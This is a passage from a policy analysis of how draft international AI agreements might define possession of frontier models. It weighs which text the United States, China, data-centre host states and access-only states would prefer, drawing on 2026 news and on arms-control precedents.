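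*The unknowing state.* Suppose a foreign company rents eight chips in F under a false name and runs a compressed copy of R without the government's knowledge. It is unclear from the plain text whether a "party" possesses models that private firms keep on its territory. If it does, F is in breach without having done anything, but if it doesn't, F becomes a convenient place to hide models.

Under the graded clause, F is not in breach unless reasonable inquiries would have found the copy. This is fair, but governments could argue that almost nothing was reasonable to check, so the annex should list minimum steps, such as keeping a register of firms that rent out AI chips. Governments do sometimes make honest discoveries, as Albania did in 2002 when it found about 16 tonnes of forgotten chemical agent in a bunker, years after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. It declared the stock and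 destroyed it.

### Which text each government would prefer

Stated positions on AI agreements do not deal with possession, so we can only infer what each group of states would want from a definition. At a White House summit in September 2026, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Donald Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

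**States with leading laboratories.** The United States would probably prefer the plain text for its own companies. They would be approved holders and could keep selling API access worldwide, while anyone who stole a copy would be in breach. But the plain text doesn't cover distillation, which the United States has complained about for much of 2026, or data centres abroad, which it already regulates. It might therefore accept the plain text for itself and ask for paragraphs 4 and 6 to bind others.

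The leading country may also prefer to wait. The opinion column *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) reports that some American policymakers want to extend their country's lead to as much as two years before negotiating with China. Mahmood doubts that this would work, because past arms-control treaties were mostly between equals or came after the weaker side had concluded that it could not win. A leader also needs a precise definition less, since it can write export controls and change them whenever it likes.

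**States whose firms publish weights.** China belongs in this group as well as the first, since most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Publishing a covered model would breach either text, so China would presumably demand an exemption for published weights. It would also resist paragraph 6, because it has defended distillation as a neutral method. If Mahmood is right that most of China's computing power comes from smuggled American chips and chips that it uses remotely, it would resist paragraph 4 too.

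Washington might quietly agree on the exemption. In August 2026 the White House left American open-weight models out of its plan for voluntary testing (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). The plan covers only closed models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, though open models might face review later if they make a leap in ability (Xinhua, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026). So the two largest powers could agree on the plain sentence with a generous exemption, which would be easy to sign but would leave the best open models unregulated.

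A state that hosts data centres, as B does, would want to avoid answering for files it cannot see. The plain text exposes B to the argument that a cloud firm on its soil "holds" whatever is on its disks, even though the text's silence on hosts looks attractive at first. The graded clause gives B more work but less risk, since it lists what a host must do and protects a state that made reasonable inquiries. B would probably accept it if the laboratory's home state shared the cost. Singapore, which had to adjust to Washington's rule on rented chips, might see some advantage in a rule it had helped to write.

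**States with access only.** F would want its businesses to use R without any duties, and it would want some protection against being cut off. These are hard to combine, and both texts provide only the first. The order of June 2026 makes the second a reasonable request. F would therefore care less about the definition than about who may become an approved holder. If only A and its allies may, F will see the agreement as a repeat of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with a permanent group of states allowed to hold what others cannot.

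F also has a reason to side with China on published weights. The 32 companies argued that open models reduce dependence on a single provider, and F's provider is in a foreign country. A government that expects never to hold R may settle for an open model some months behind R, if the agreement lets its people keep the files.
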